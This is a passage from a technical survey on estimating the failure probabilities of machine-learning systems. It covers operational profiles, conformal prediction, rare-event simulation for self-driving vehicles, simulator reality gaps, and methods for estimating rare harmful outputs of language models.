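The missing detail makes no difference until the first failure, after which it matters a great deal. Suppose the log shows that the failure was a false alarm. The assessor's stated belief may allow for a good monitor that very rarely misses dangers and never raises false alarms. If the worst prior puts all the belief in a good monitor on that kind, a single false alarm rules it out, and the posterior probability that the monitor is good falls permanently to zero. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred can't tell whether it was a false alarm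 or a missed danger, so the same method gives a higher posterior probability, which further clean operation can restore to 95%.

The permanent zero results from allowing for monitors that never make one type of error, which real classifiers hardly ever achieve. Salako and Muhammad avoid it by assuming that each type of error has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. Recovery is then possible, but after about 9 × 10¹¹ classifications without a failure, making up for one failure of known type takes roughly 10¹³ more, about a thousand times as many as you would expect from the coarse record.

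If no one knows which of the monitor's errors were false alarms and which were missed dangers, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible split and using the lowest. Logs that recorded the type of each error would make this unnecessary, but they are hard to produce. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether the car would have hit something if it had kept going.

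## Adjusting a measured error rate to the conditions of use

Upper bounds from testing hold only if each kind of input appears in the test set as often as it does in real use, and in most test sets for neural networks it doesn't. Developers collect difficult images on purpose or take whatever a public dataset offers, so the mix of situations differs from the mix on the road. Some of the images are also mislabeled. In use, the network will also receive inputs that its developers never meant it to handle, such as a foreign stop sign. Engineers have to correct for all of this before they can use a test-set error rate as a failure probability.

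### Dividing the inputs into cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, correct for the mix of situations. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate two quantities for each cell, then multiply and add:

P(misclassification) = Σ P(cell i) · λᵢ, summed over all cells

P(cell i) is the probability that the next input in use falls in cell i, which is a group of inputs, and λᵢ is the share of that cell that the network misclassifies. The failure probability is the sum of P(cell i) × λᵢ over all cells. This is the same sum that defines a failure probability, taken over groups of inputs instead of single ones.

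Each cell must be small enough that every input in it has the same correct answer. An assessor can then produce many slight variations of one labelled image and count how many the network gets wrong, without labelling each variation.

Here is the calculation for the stop-sign network in the southern city, with three cells that are far larger than real ones would be.

| Cell | Share of test set | Share of signs in use | λ, share missed | Misses in use |
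|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view in daylight | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.0002 | 0.00019 |
| Rain or darkness | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.00016 |
| Glare, snow or partly hidden | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.065 | 0.00065 |
| **Total** | 1 | 1 | | **0.001** |

On the test set, the network misses 0.60 × 0.0002 + 0.25 × 0.004 + 0.15 × 0.065, or about 1.1% of signs. This is eleven times its miss rate in the city, because the developers tested so many difficult signs. A test set of only clear views would give a miss rate one-fifth of the city's.

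The third cell contains 1% of the signs and causes 65% of the misses, so errors in its row matter most. If such signs make up 2% of those in use, and the share of clear views is lower by the same amount, the total miss rate rises to 0.00165. The cell's miss rate of 0.065 is also uncertain. If it comes from 13 misses in 200 images, the exact 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 11%, which gives a total between 0.0007 and 0.0014.

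Dong and colleagues developed the model further and tried it on benchmark data and on simulated autonomous underwater vehicles.

For images, there are too many cells to evaluate them all. Even if each pixel's range is divided only into dark and light, the space of 28-by-28 greyscale images has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, cells, and nearly all of them contain no image that anyone has ever taken. A few thousand examples are also too few to estimate a probability density directly in 784 dimensions. One workaround is to train a second network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers, estimate the density of those numbers, and evaluate only a sample of cells near real data. The failure probability then depends on how the second network groups images, which is a new assumption that must be justified in the safety case. Testing slight variations of a clear image also provides little evidence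 about the same sign under snow, which lies in another cell.

### Estimating how often each situation occurs

Engineers can at least estimate an operational profile without waiting for failures, by drawing recordings at random from a fleet and counting how many fall into each situation. Rare situations require large samples. Estimating a frequency of 1% to within a tenth of its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 randomly chosen signs. An equally precise estimate for the snow-covered signs in the first example, which made up 0.02% of the city's signs, takes about 1.9 million.

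This adjustment is harder for a language model because a situation might combine the user's purpose, language and expertise with the type of document and the earlier conversation. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that a public dataset is only a proxy unless someone establishes how it relates to the intended use. Deployment records also have gaps, since they may contain few examples of important groups of tasks and users may give feedback selectively.

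The paper cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the model answers about 84% of them correctly, and if the proportions are reversed, it answers about 62% correctly. Both of these mixes are illustrative, as were those in the evaluation, and nobody had measured what real users ask.

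### Estimating performance in named situations

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into cells that people can name, one for each combination of conditions such as weather and time of day. They keep a separate estimate of the component's performance for each cell. They want to fill in these estimates with data from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a real vehicle without influencing it. If the vehicle's situation is uncertain, the method splits the evidence between the possible cells according to their probabilities. For example, if the probability of rain is 80% and that of dry weather is 20%, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

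Herd and colleagues tested the method on YOLOv12, a network that detects objects in images, using 10,000 road images from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset. These are some of their results for detecting people.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
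| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The estimates are posterior means under a uniform prior, which adds one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss to each row. The prior makes little difference except in fog, where the raw rate is 5/22, or 23%.

The fog result shows that an overall rate can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Herd and colleagues treat the result mainly as a gap in the data that calls for more testing or for keeping the system out of fog, but it is stronger evidence of a real weakness than this suggests. If the 22 cases were independent, a network that detected 65% of people in fog would detect five or fewer of the 22 only about once in 16,000 tests. The cases may not be independent, because several people can appear in the same foggy photograph.

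To get a single figure for the component, the method weights each situation by how often it occurs. Herd and colleagues take these frequencies from the test images, so the weighted average is again 65.3%. A different operational profile would change it, but only slightly in this case. If 5% of people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, instead of 0.09%, the overall miss rate would rise from 35% to 37%.

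The stated uncertainty does change. The variance is 21 times as large as for the pooled data, so the weighted estimate is about as uncertain as one from 1,150 people instead of 24,650. Its 95% interval would be roughly 62.6% to 68.1%, compared with 64.7% to 65.9% for the pooled data. Herd and colleagues argue that the narrow interval may be overconfident because it assumes constant conditions. But if the test images were a random sample from real use, the narrow interval would be correct, since a randomly chosen person would have the same overall chance of detection however anyone grouped the images. The wider interval is a sensible caution when the mix in use may differ, but its width comes from the method's rules for combining beliefs, not from any measured difference between test and use.

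Misidentifying the conditions can distort estimates for rare ones. Suppose the vehicle misclassifies 1% of clear daytime cases as fog at dawn or dusk. That adds about 42 cases to the fog category, most of them detections, and raises the estimated detection rate in fog from 25% to 51%. Herd and colleagues ran a similar test and concluded that such errors mainly blur the differences between conditions without causing overconfidence. In this example, however, their formula would reduce the uncertainty for fog from 0.083 to 0.030, making the estimate appear more certain even though it had become less accurate.

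The number of situations is also a problem here, though a smaller one than with pixels. Ten conditions with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, more than twice the number of people in the test. Herd and colleagues had only one case of a truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. The method estimates the detection rate for this combination at 33%, which comes almost entirely from the prior.

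Even a situation with plenty of data may be defined too broadly. At night, the network might miss people in dark clothes far more often than others. Missing someone close to the car is also worse than missing a distant figure behind a parked van, but the 35% miss rate counts both equally, so it isn't yet the probability of a dangerous failure. The method also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so its estimate responds slowly if performance declines.

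### Inputs outside the scope and wrong labels

A profile made of known situations omits any situation that nobody listed. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) adds one term for inputs from unlisted situations and another for wrong labels.

Kläs and colleagues also use the example of a stop-sign detector, intended for public streets in Germany. The target is 99.99% confidence that the probability of the detector missing a stop sign without giving a warning is below 0.002. They calculate that, in a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the detector has to miss fewer than 149. That is a measured rate of just under 0.0015, and the gap below 0.002 allows for chance, much as the exact binomial bound does.

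This is enough only if the detector never leaves its scope. In reality, the car may cross into France, or Germany may introduce a new design of stop sign. Since nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope, Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails there. With their other corrections, the calculation is

P(miss without warning) ≤ (1 − s)(1 − d)(m + w) + s(1 − g)

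where

- m is the upper bound on the miss rate from testing
- w is the share of wrong labels
- s is the probability that an input lies outside the scope
- d is the share of misses that a monitor detects while the car is driving
- g is the share of out-of-scope inputs that the car recognises as such.

(Their own version leaves out a product of three small numbers, which changes none of the figures below.)

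The term w covers stop signs that the person labelling the images overlooked. If the network overlooks one too, its answer agrees with the label and the miss goes uncounted. Signs that are hard for people to see are often hard for networks as well, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the network also missed every sign the labeller overlooked.

The table gives the highest value of m that still meets the target as they add each piece of evidence.

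| Evidence included | Correct labels | 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope inputs, s = 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Monitor that detects misses, d = 0.30 | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| GPS check for leaving Germany, g = 0.495 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

With testing only, wrong labels cut the permitted number of misses from under 149 to under 64. Adding out-of-scope inputs would lower the limit to about 25 misses in 100,000.

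The monitor and the GPS check make up much of this loss. In the example, the monitor detects 85 out of 200 misses, which supports a detection rate of at least 30% at 99.99% confidence. The GPS check assumes that half of all out-of-scope inputs occur abroad and that the car recognises 99% of those. Kläs and colleagues consider more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs worth having as a last line of defence, but don't give credit for them. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm, but they have no representative collection of out-of-scope inputs on which to measure how many it catches. *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning*, from Kläs and colleagues' institute, Fraunhofer IESE, demonstrates checks of this kind on German traffic signs, using statistical distances between current inputs and earlier data.

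The weak point is s. Statistics alone usually can't supply it, so Kläs and colleagues suggest combining expert judgement with fleet data on where cars have driven and how often traffic signs change. In their example, s takes up a quarter of the target. If it were 0.002 and the car couldn't recognise the inputs that s counts, even a perfect detector would miss the target. The 99.99% confidence therefore applies only to the test result, unless the experts can defend their estimate of s at the same level. Kläs and colleagues sensibly let s grow over time, as streets and signs change, so a safety case that passes with s = 0.0005 may fail a few years later with the same network.

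### Generalization bounds

Machine learning theory offers bounds of its own. A generalization bound limits a network's true error rate using its error on the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + f(H, D, δ)

where H is the set of networks that training could have produced and D is the training data. Kaindl and Kramer proposed in 2020 to feed such bounds into the hazard analysis of the whole system. If the bound is too high, developers would add training data, especially difficult cases, and try again.

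The bounds are usually far too loose for this. In the simplest textbook version, f is √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n) for n training images. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each could take |H| = 2^32,000,000 different forms, and 100,000 images then give f ≈ 10.5, or 1,050%. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound guarantees nothing. Better bounds exist, but Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the ones they hoped to use still differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude. They found those bounds more promising for choosing between networks.

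A generalization bound also requires future inputs to follow the same distribution as the training data. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that deliberately adding difficult cases may break this assumption. With a separate test set from the right distribution, the binomial bound can give a much tighter figure, so a generalization bound adds little to a safety case.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is more useful because it adjusts the system to meet a chosen error rate. Suppose the network scores every image for how much it resembles a stop sign. The developer runs the network on 999 stop signs that weren't used in training, takes the lowest score as a threshold, and has the car treat anything that scores at or above it as a possible stop sign. The next stop sign then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring below the threshold, provided it comes from the same distribution as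 the other 999.

This works for any network, however poor. A poor one will have such a low threshold that the car also brakes for billboards.

The 1 in 1,000 is an average over all the sets of 999 signs that the developer might have drawn. For the threshold chosen, there is a 37% chance that the miss rate is above 0.001. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.001, the developer needs 2,995 signs, the same number as in a test with no failures. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to establish a low failure probability.

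The guarantee is also an average over situations. If 1% of signs are snowy and the car misses a tenth of those, the car can meet the guarantee and still be dangerous in snow. The developer can set a separate threshold for snow, but that requires another 999 snowy signs. When conditions change, the developer can restore the guarantee by reweighting the signs if they know how much more or less common each situation has become. That again requires an operational profile.

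### Estimates from the network's own confidence

Another approach, which needs no new labels, estimates a network's accuracy on images from the road by averaging its confidence on them. This works if the network is calibrated, meaning that it is right in 90% of the cases where its confidence is 90%, and likewise at every other level. Kivimäki (2025), in *Confidence-based monitoring*, points out that calibration typically gets worse when the mix of inputs shifts, which is when an operator most needs the estimate. His method recalibrates the confidence for the new mix.

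Such an adaptation can work when the labelled data contain the same situations as the conditions of use, but in different proportions. It can't account for situations missing from the data. In the northern town, half-covered signs made up 2% of the total. If the labelled data included none, the adjusted rate would not reflect them, even though missing them all would by itself produce a miss rate twenty times the one in a thousand measured in the city.

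## Estimating rare failures in simulation

In a simulator, engineers can cover any number of stop signs with snow and choose how badly other drivers behave, without endangering anyone. They can also run many simulations at once, so simulation is an obvious way to study failures too rare for road tests. But counting simulated failures still takes a very large number of runs.

### Plain random simulation

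In Monte Carlo simulation, the simplest method, engineers draw the conditions of each run at random, with the same probabilities as in real use, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. For a small failure probability p and N runs, Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give the typical relative error of the result as

relative error ≈ 1/√(N·p)

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% takes 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.1²), or 100 million runs. That many runs would produce about 100 failures, the number needed for 10% precision at any small probability. An upper bound takes fewer runs. Three million runs without a failure would show at 95% confidence that the probability is below 10⁻⁶, though not how far below.

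*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the software of a self-driving truck in simulation, where each run took about 47 seconds. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years and, at the study's price of $1.20 per machine-hour, cost about $1.6 million. A large company could afford that for one traffic situation, but hardly for thousands of situations after every software update.

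A major strength of plain simulation is that its accuracy depends only on N and p, regardless of how many random inputs there are or how irregularly the failures are scattered among them. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, notes that engineers often use plain simulation to check faster methods.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. The engineers draw each run's conditions x from an altered distribution Q instead of the true distribution P, and weight every failure by the ratio of the two:

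p ≈ (1/N) · Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), summed over all N runs

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. A condition that Q makes a thousand times too common gets a weight of one thousandth.

Suppose the imaginary car collides only when another vehicle cuts in less than five metres ahead of it. One cut-in in 100,000 is that tight, and the car collides in a tenth of those, so the true probability is 10⁻⁶ per cut-in. The engineers now make half of all simulated cut-ins tight, which gives each tight one a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. In 1,000 runs they see about 500 tight cut-ins and 50 collisions:

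50 × (2 × 10⁻⁵) / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶

The relative error is about 14%, and 1,900 runs would bring it down to 10%.

This works because the engineers knew where the danger was. If the car has a second weakness, and collides in a tenth of the cases where a vehicle cuts in with plenty of room and then brakes hard, their estimate can be wrong. If such cases also make up one cut-in in 100,000, the true collision probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶. The engineers don't know about this weakness, so they leave the other half of their runs as in ordinary traffic. They will almost certainly see no collision of this kind and will still report 10⁻⁶ with an error of 14%. The formula is still correct on average, but only because about one in 2,000 batches of 1,000 runs would contain one of these collisions, which would have a weight of 2 and produce an estimate of about 0.002. Nearly all the other batches give about half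 the true value.

Beck and Zuev show the same thing by running each method 100 times on a set of equations for fluid convection disturbed by random noise. Two separate groups of disturbances push this system out of its normal range.

| Method | Average estimate | Spread between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 17% |
| Importance sampling aimed at both groups | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 8.3% |
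| Importance sampling aimed at one group | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 5.5% |

The wrong answer has the smallest spread, so a small spread is no evidence that the engineers have found every way to fail.

The danger grows with the number of random inputs. When Beck and Zuev went from 10 inputs to 100, importance sampling strongly underestimated the probability even when aimed at both groups. A driving simulation that adds fresh sensor noise at every time step can easily have hundreds. Programs that search for a good Q automatically can fall into the same trap. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, explain that a search which keeps moving a single distribution toward the best sample so far can settle on one kind of failure and neglect the others, and they adapt several distributions at once instead. (*Rare Event Estimation via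 Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a similar problem for text generated by language models.)

Leaving some runs as in ordinary traffic at least limits the weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this to derive an upper bound that holds for a finite number of runs. With confidence 1 − β,

p ≤ m + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

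where m and V are the mean and variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. In their test on a simulated drone, a million runs gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from the exact binomial bound, for a true value of about 0.0137.

For very rare failures, this guarantee takes so many runs that importance sampling loses its advantage over plain simulation. In the cut-in example W is 2, and at 95% confidence the bound's last term alone stays above 10⁻⁶ until the engineers have done 17 million runs. Plain simulation would need 3 million runs without a failure to show that the probability is below 10⁻⁶. Importance sampling can produce a good estimate of a one-in-a-million probability from a few thousand runs, but this bound can't certify the estimate with anywhere near that few.

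### Subset simulation

Subset simulation needs less advance knowledge of where the failures are. Zuev explains the idea with coin flips. The probability of twenty heads in a row is about one in a million, which would take a long time to measure directly, but it is the product of twenty probabilities of one half, each easy to measure.

For the car, the engineers first run 1,000 ordinary simulations and rank them by how close the car came to another vehicle. The closest 100 set the first threshold, say four metres, which one run in ten crosses. The engineers then make small random changes to the inputs of those 100 runs and reject any change that takes the car back outside four metres. This gives them 900 new runs, and so 1,000 in all that cross the first threshold. The closest 100 of these set the next threshold, perhaps two and a half metres, and so on until a tenth of the runs end in a collision.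 If that takes six stages, the estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

from 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs.

Using fewer runs makes the estimate less precise. If all runs were independent, each stage would have a relative error of 9.5%, and six stages together would have √6 times that, or 23%. But every new run is a variation on an old one, so the runs are correlated. With the amount of correlation Beck and Zuev consider typical, the error is nearly 50%. Getting it down to 10% takes about 130,000 runs, which is still roughly 800 times fewer than plain simulation needs. The number of runs grows slowly as failures become rarer. A probability of 10⁻⁹ takes only 2.25 times as many runs as 10⁻⁶.

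A related method, multilevel splitting, restarts each run that crossed the threshold from the moment it crossed and draws new random events from that point. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies it to a car changing lanes around an obstacle, where the randomness comes from perception errors. Splitting saves time by not simulating the beginning of each run again, but it can miss rare failures. In Beck and Zuev's example, it estimated the probability of the rarest failures as zero, while the version that varies whole runs still gave a usable estimate.

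Both methods depend on a good measure of how close a run came to failure. Distance works well for a car that brakes slightly too late, but less well for a perception network. If the network barely detected a child and the car stopped in good time, the run would rank as perfectly safe. A run in which the car squeezed past a parked van would rank as dangerous, so the later stages would explore more runs like that one.

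*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study that presented recent research to 21 practitioners at a car company. They said they already used methods similar to subset simulation but struggled with the number of variables in a traffic scenario.

### Finding failures in a self-driving truck

Most research on dangerous simulated scenarios aims to generate them, not to estimate how often they occur. Of the 17 papers that Song and colleagues reviewed, 16 focus on generating critical scenarios, and the summaries mention estimating a failure probability for only one of them. A developer who wants to fix a fault needs an example of it, however unlikely, but a safety case with a numerical claim requires an estimate of how often the fault occurs.

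Adaptive stress testing belongs to the first kind. It uses reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train a program to disturb the system under test. The program scores best when it causes a collision using disturbances that are as likely as possible. By contrast, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) starts from a distribution of ordinary traffic behaviour and uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of an accident. It applies this method to OpenPilot, a commercial driving system by Comma AI.

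In 2026, Warner and colleagues from Stanford University and the truck developer Torc Robotics applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulated highway scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared three ways of choosing the errors. Plain simulation drew them from an assumed distribution, adaptive stress testing learned to choose harmful ones, and diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trained a generative model on the 30% of runs that came closest to a collision.

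| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Each of the two search methods also had 1,000 training runs beforehand. A simple driver model from the academic literature collided in 40.1% of plain simulations, so collisions were much harder to find with the truck's software. Diffusion-based sampling found nine collisions. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid colliding, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software.

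The study found failures but did not estimate their probability. The 94.6% measures how well the program learned to cause collisions. Most of those collisions followed a similar pattern, and they required errors much less likely than those found by diffusion-based sampling. The 3.1% isn't a failure probability either, because the generative model had learned to produce dangerous errors. Warner and colleagues define their goal as sampling failures in proportion to their likelihood, which leaves out a constant factor, the failure probability.

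Only the zero-collision result bounds the collision probability. By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a collision give an upper bound of 0.15% per cut-in at 95% confidence, for this one scenario and the assumed errors.

### Traffic and sensor models

Even a method that estimates a probability takes the true distribution P, the operational profile, as given, and nothing in the simulation would reveal an error in it. If one cut-in in 100,000 is tight, measuring that frequency to within 10% takes about ten million recorded cut-ins, so the need for traffic data offsets part of the work that the simulator saves.

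Developers with less data usually fit a curve to ordinary driving and extend it to extreme cases. The choice of curve can matter more than everything else in the calculation. Suppose how hard other drivers brake is modeled with either a normal distribution or a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, and both have the same mean and standard deviation. The probability of braking more than two standard deviations from the mean is 4.6% under the normal distribution and 4.9% under the t distribution. For braking more than five standard deviations from the mean, the probability is about 2,300 times higher under the t distribution.

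Sensor errors raise the same difficulty. Warner and colleagues assumed an error distribution for the truck's sensors rather than measuring them. The position errors are normally distributed and grow with distance, with a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road for a vehicle 50 metres ahead. They describe this as an upper bound, since a sensor that meets the requirement should do no worse.

That holds for the size of the errors but not for their pattern over time. The study adds the log-probabilities of individual time steps, which treats the errors as independent. Under that assumption, the chance that a sensor misplaces a vehicle to the left by at least one standard deviation for 20 steps in a row is about 10⁻¹⁶, but a badly calibrated sensor could do it on every trip. This matters because Warner and colleagues found that a leftward bias was necessary to cause a collision. The noise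 model also cannot represent a vehicle that the perception system fails to detect.

### Simulated and real failures

The simulator can also be wrong about what happens next. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) checked this with a small model car on indoor tracks and a detailed digital copy of both. It tested two driving systems, a modular one that detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path, and an end-to-end network that turns camera images into driving commands. The table shows the tests in which simulation and reality gave different results.

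| Test | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Modular system, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| End-to-end network, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| End-to-end network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On a track with easier obstacles, neither system failed in either setting. The numbers are small, but a complete reversal such as five failures against none is unlikely to be chance. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, the real car stopped failing, so the failures came from its perception, which the simulator had made unrealistically accurate. Blending virtual obstacles into the real car's sensor data reproduced the real number of failures in all three tests. Tests on a model car in a laboratory can't establish how large the gap is for a commercial simulator, but they show that a simulator can produce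 too many failures or too few, and that the gap can appear mainly in hard cases.

There is little evidence from full-size systems on safety outcomes, which a safety case needs most. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compare sensor data or perception, but only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions. A more realistic image may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error may determine whether it brakes soon enough. The review also notes that repeating a simulation reduces sampling error but not errors in the model.

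Practitioners know about the problem. In *From Research to Practice*, five of them at the car company rated twelve open questions about testing, and the question of how to validate a simulator came third, at 4.2 out of 5. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) conducted interviews at nine companies for *In the Driver's Seat*. One researcher told them that software simulation can't expose hardware failures or delays, which require tests with physical equipment.

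### Paired tests

Developers can correct for a simulator's errors by running the same tests in simulation and in reality. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses the paired results to adjust the simulated average. With enough simulation, this cuts the number of real tests needed to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, or about a fifth when ρ is 0.9. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses similar pairs to compute valid confidence intervals for real performance.

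A fifth is a welcome saving for common outcomes, but a fifth of 100 million is still about 20 million real tests. A simple inequality shows why pairing helps so little with rare failures:

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure that the simulation misses)

Importance sampling or subset simulation can make the first term very precise. Only real tests can bound the second. If 3,000 pairs include no missed failure, the bound is 0.1%. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million such pairs, which is as many real tests as the developer would need without a simulator.

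The developer can do better for a danger that is already known. Suppose it stages the tight cut-in 3,000 times on a test track, and the simulator misses no failure. If those trials represent tight cut-ins on the road, the simulator misses a failure in at most 0.1% of tight cut-ins, at 95% confidence. Tight cut-ins make up one cut-in in 100,000, so the missed failures add at most 10⁻⁸ to the failure probability. The trials provide no evidence about the other 99,999 cut-ins, including the ones where the vehicle ahead leaves plenty of room and then brakes hard.

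## Estimating rare outputs of language models

A developer can test a language model without a simulator by sending the finished model the same queries that users send, but it is hard to run enough of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. If 10,000 test queries produce no harmful answer, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of harmful answers, which could still mean 300,000 in a billion queries. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a harmful answer, and someone would have to check every answer.

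When a language model is in use, both the query it receives and the words sampled for its reply are random. Most of the research varies one and holds the other fixed.

### One token from a random input

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, reduced the problem to a form in which they could check the results. They asked how often a model outputs one particular token (a word or part of a word) when its input is a random string of tokens. Their models always output the most likely next token, so all the chance lies in the input:

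P(failure) = P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D

Here M(x) is the model's output for the input x, t is the target token and D is the input distribution. Wu and Hilton defined eight such distributions, including random English words and snippets of Python code that end in a colon. They tested small transformer language models with one, two or four layers. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to obtain reference probabilities, then chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, and with plain sampling the target would usually not appear in that many runs.

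One approach, a form of importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the target output by making helpful tokens more common. The simpler version adjusts each input position separately, so it misses combinations, such as when the model outputs the target only if the last two tokens match. A more elaborate version changes one token at a time and takes the whole input into account. It did better on the larger models.

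A search that finds no triggering input gives an estimate of zero, which is useless in a safety case. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that yields a given code, but it is easy to estimate that code's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

Their alternative, activation extrapolation, needs no triggering input. It records the network's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output, for n random inputs. It splits each set of activations into a part a that lies along a direction favouring the target and a remainder b, then combines every a with every b:

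estimate = (number of pairs (i, j) for which aᵢ + bⱼ produces the target) / n²

This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that a and b are independent, much as the product rule does for two sensors. The split only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is weaker.

In the experiments, searching for inputs that trigger the rare output gave the best estimates, and activation extrapolation also beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still want better extrapolation methods, because a search can't work when those inputs are too hard to find.

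### Underestimates and overestimates

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu studied the same models and target tokens. They found that activation extrapolation tends to overestimate their probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their method fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations and applies splitting to it, with thresholds based on how close a sample comes to producing the target token.

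Which method is better depends on how much an underestimate costs. Wu and Hilton had scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the formula

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

If the true probability is 10⁻⁷, this formula gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate of 10⁻⁸ but only 1.4 for an estimate of 10⁻⁶. For estimates a thousand times too low and a thousand times too high, the penalties are 992 and 5.9. Activation extrapolation beats splitting under this formula because its errors are mostly overestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised errors in both directions equally, splitting did better at all three model sizes.

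Overestimates are preferable to underestimates in a safety case, but researchers observed the tendency to overestimate in networks with at most four layers, and nothing guarantees it in larger ones. Splitting can also find activations that no actual text would produce. The errors vary from token to token, with a spread of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude depending on the method and setting. The reference values are themselves imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

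A single token is also a poor stand-in for harm. If one token were dangerous, the developer could simply filter it out.

### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use more realistic queries and large commercial models. For each test query, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses in testing may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, which is information that a simple count of failures misses.

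The forecast uses only the highest values. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and for many distributions, extreme value theory predicts that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

ln(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

with a negative slope a. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then convert the result back into a probability:

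worst elicitation probability among n queries ≈ exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

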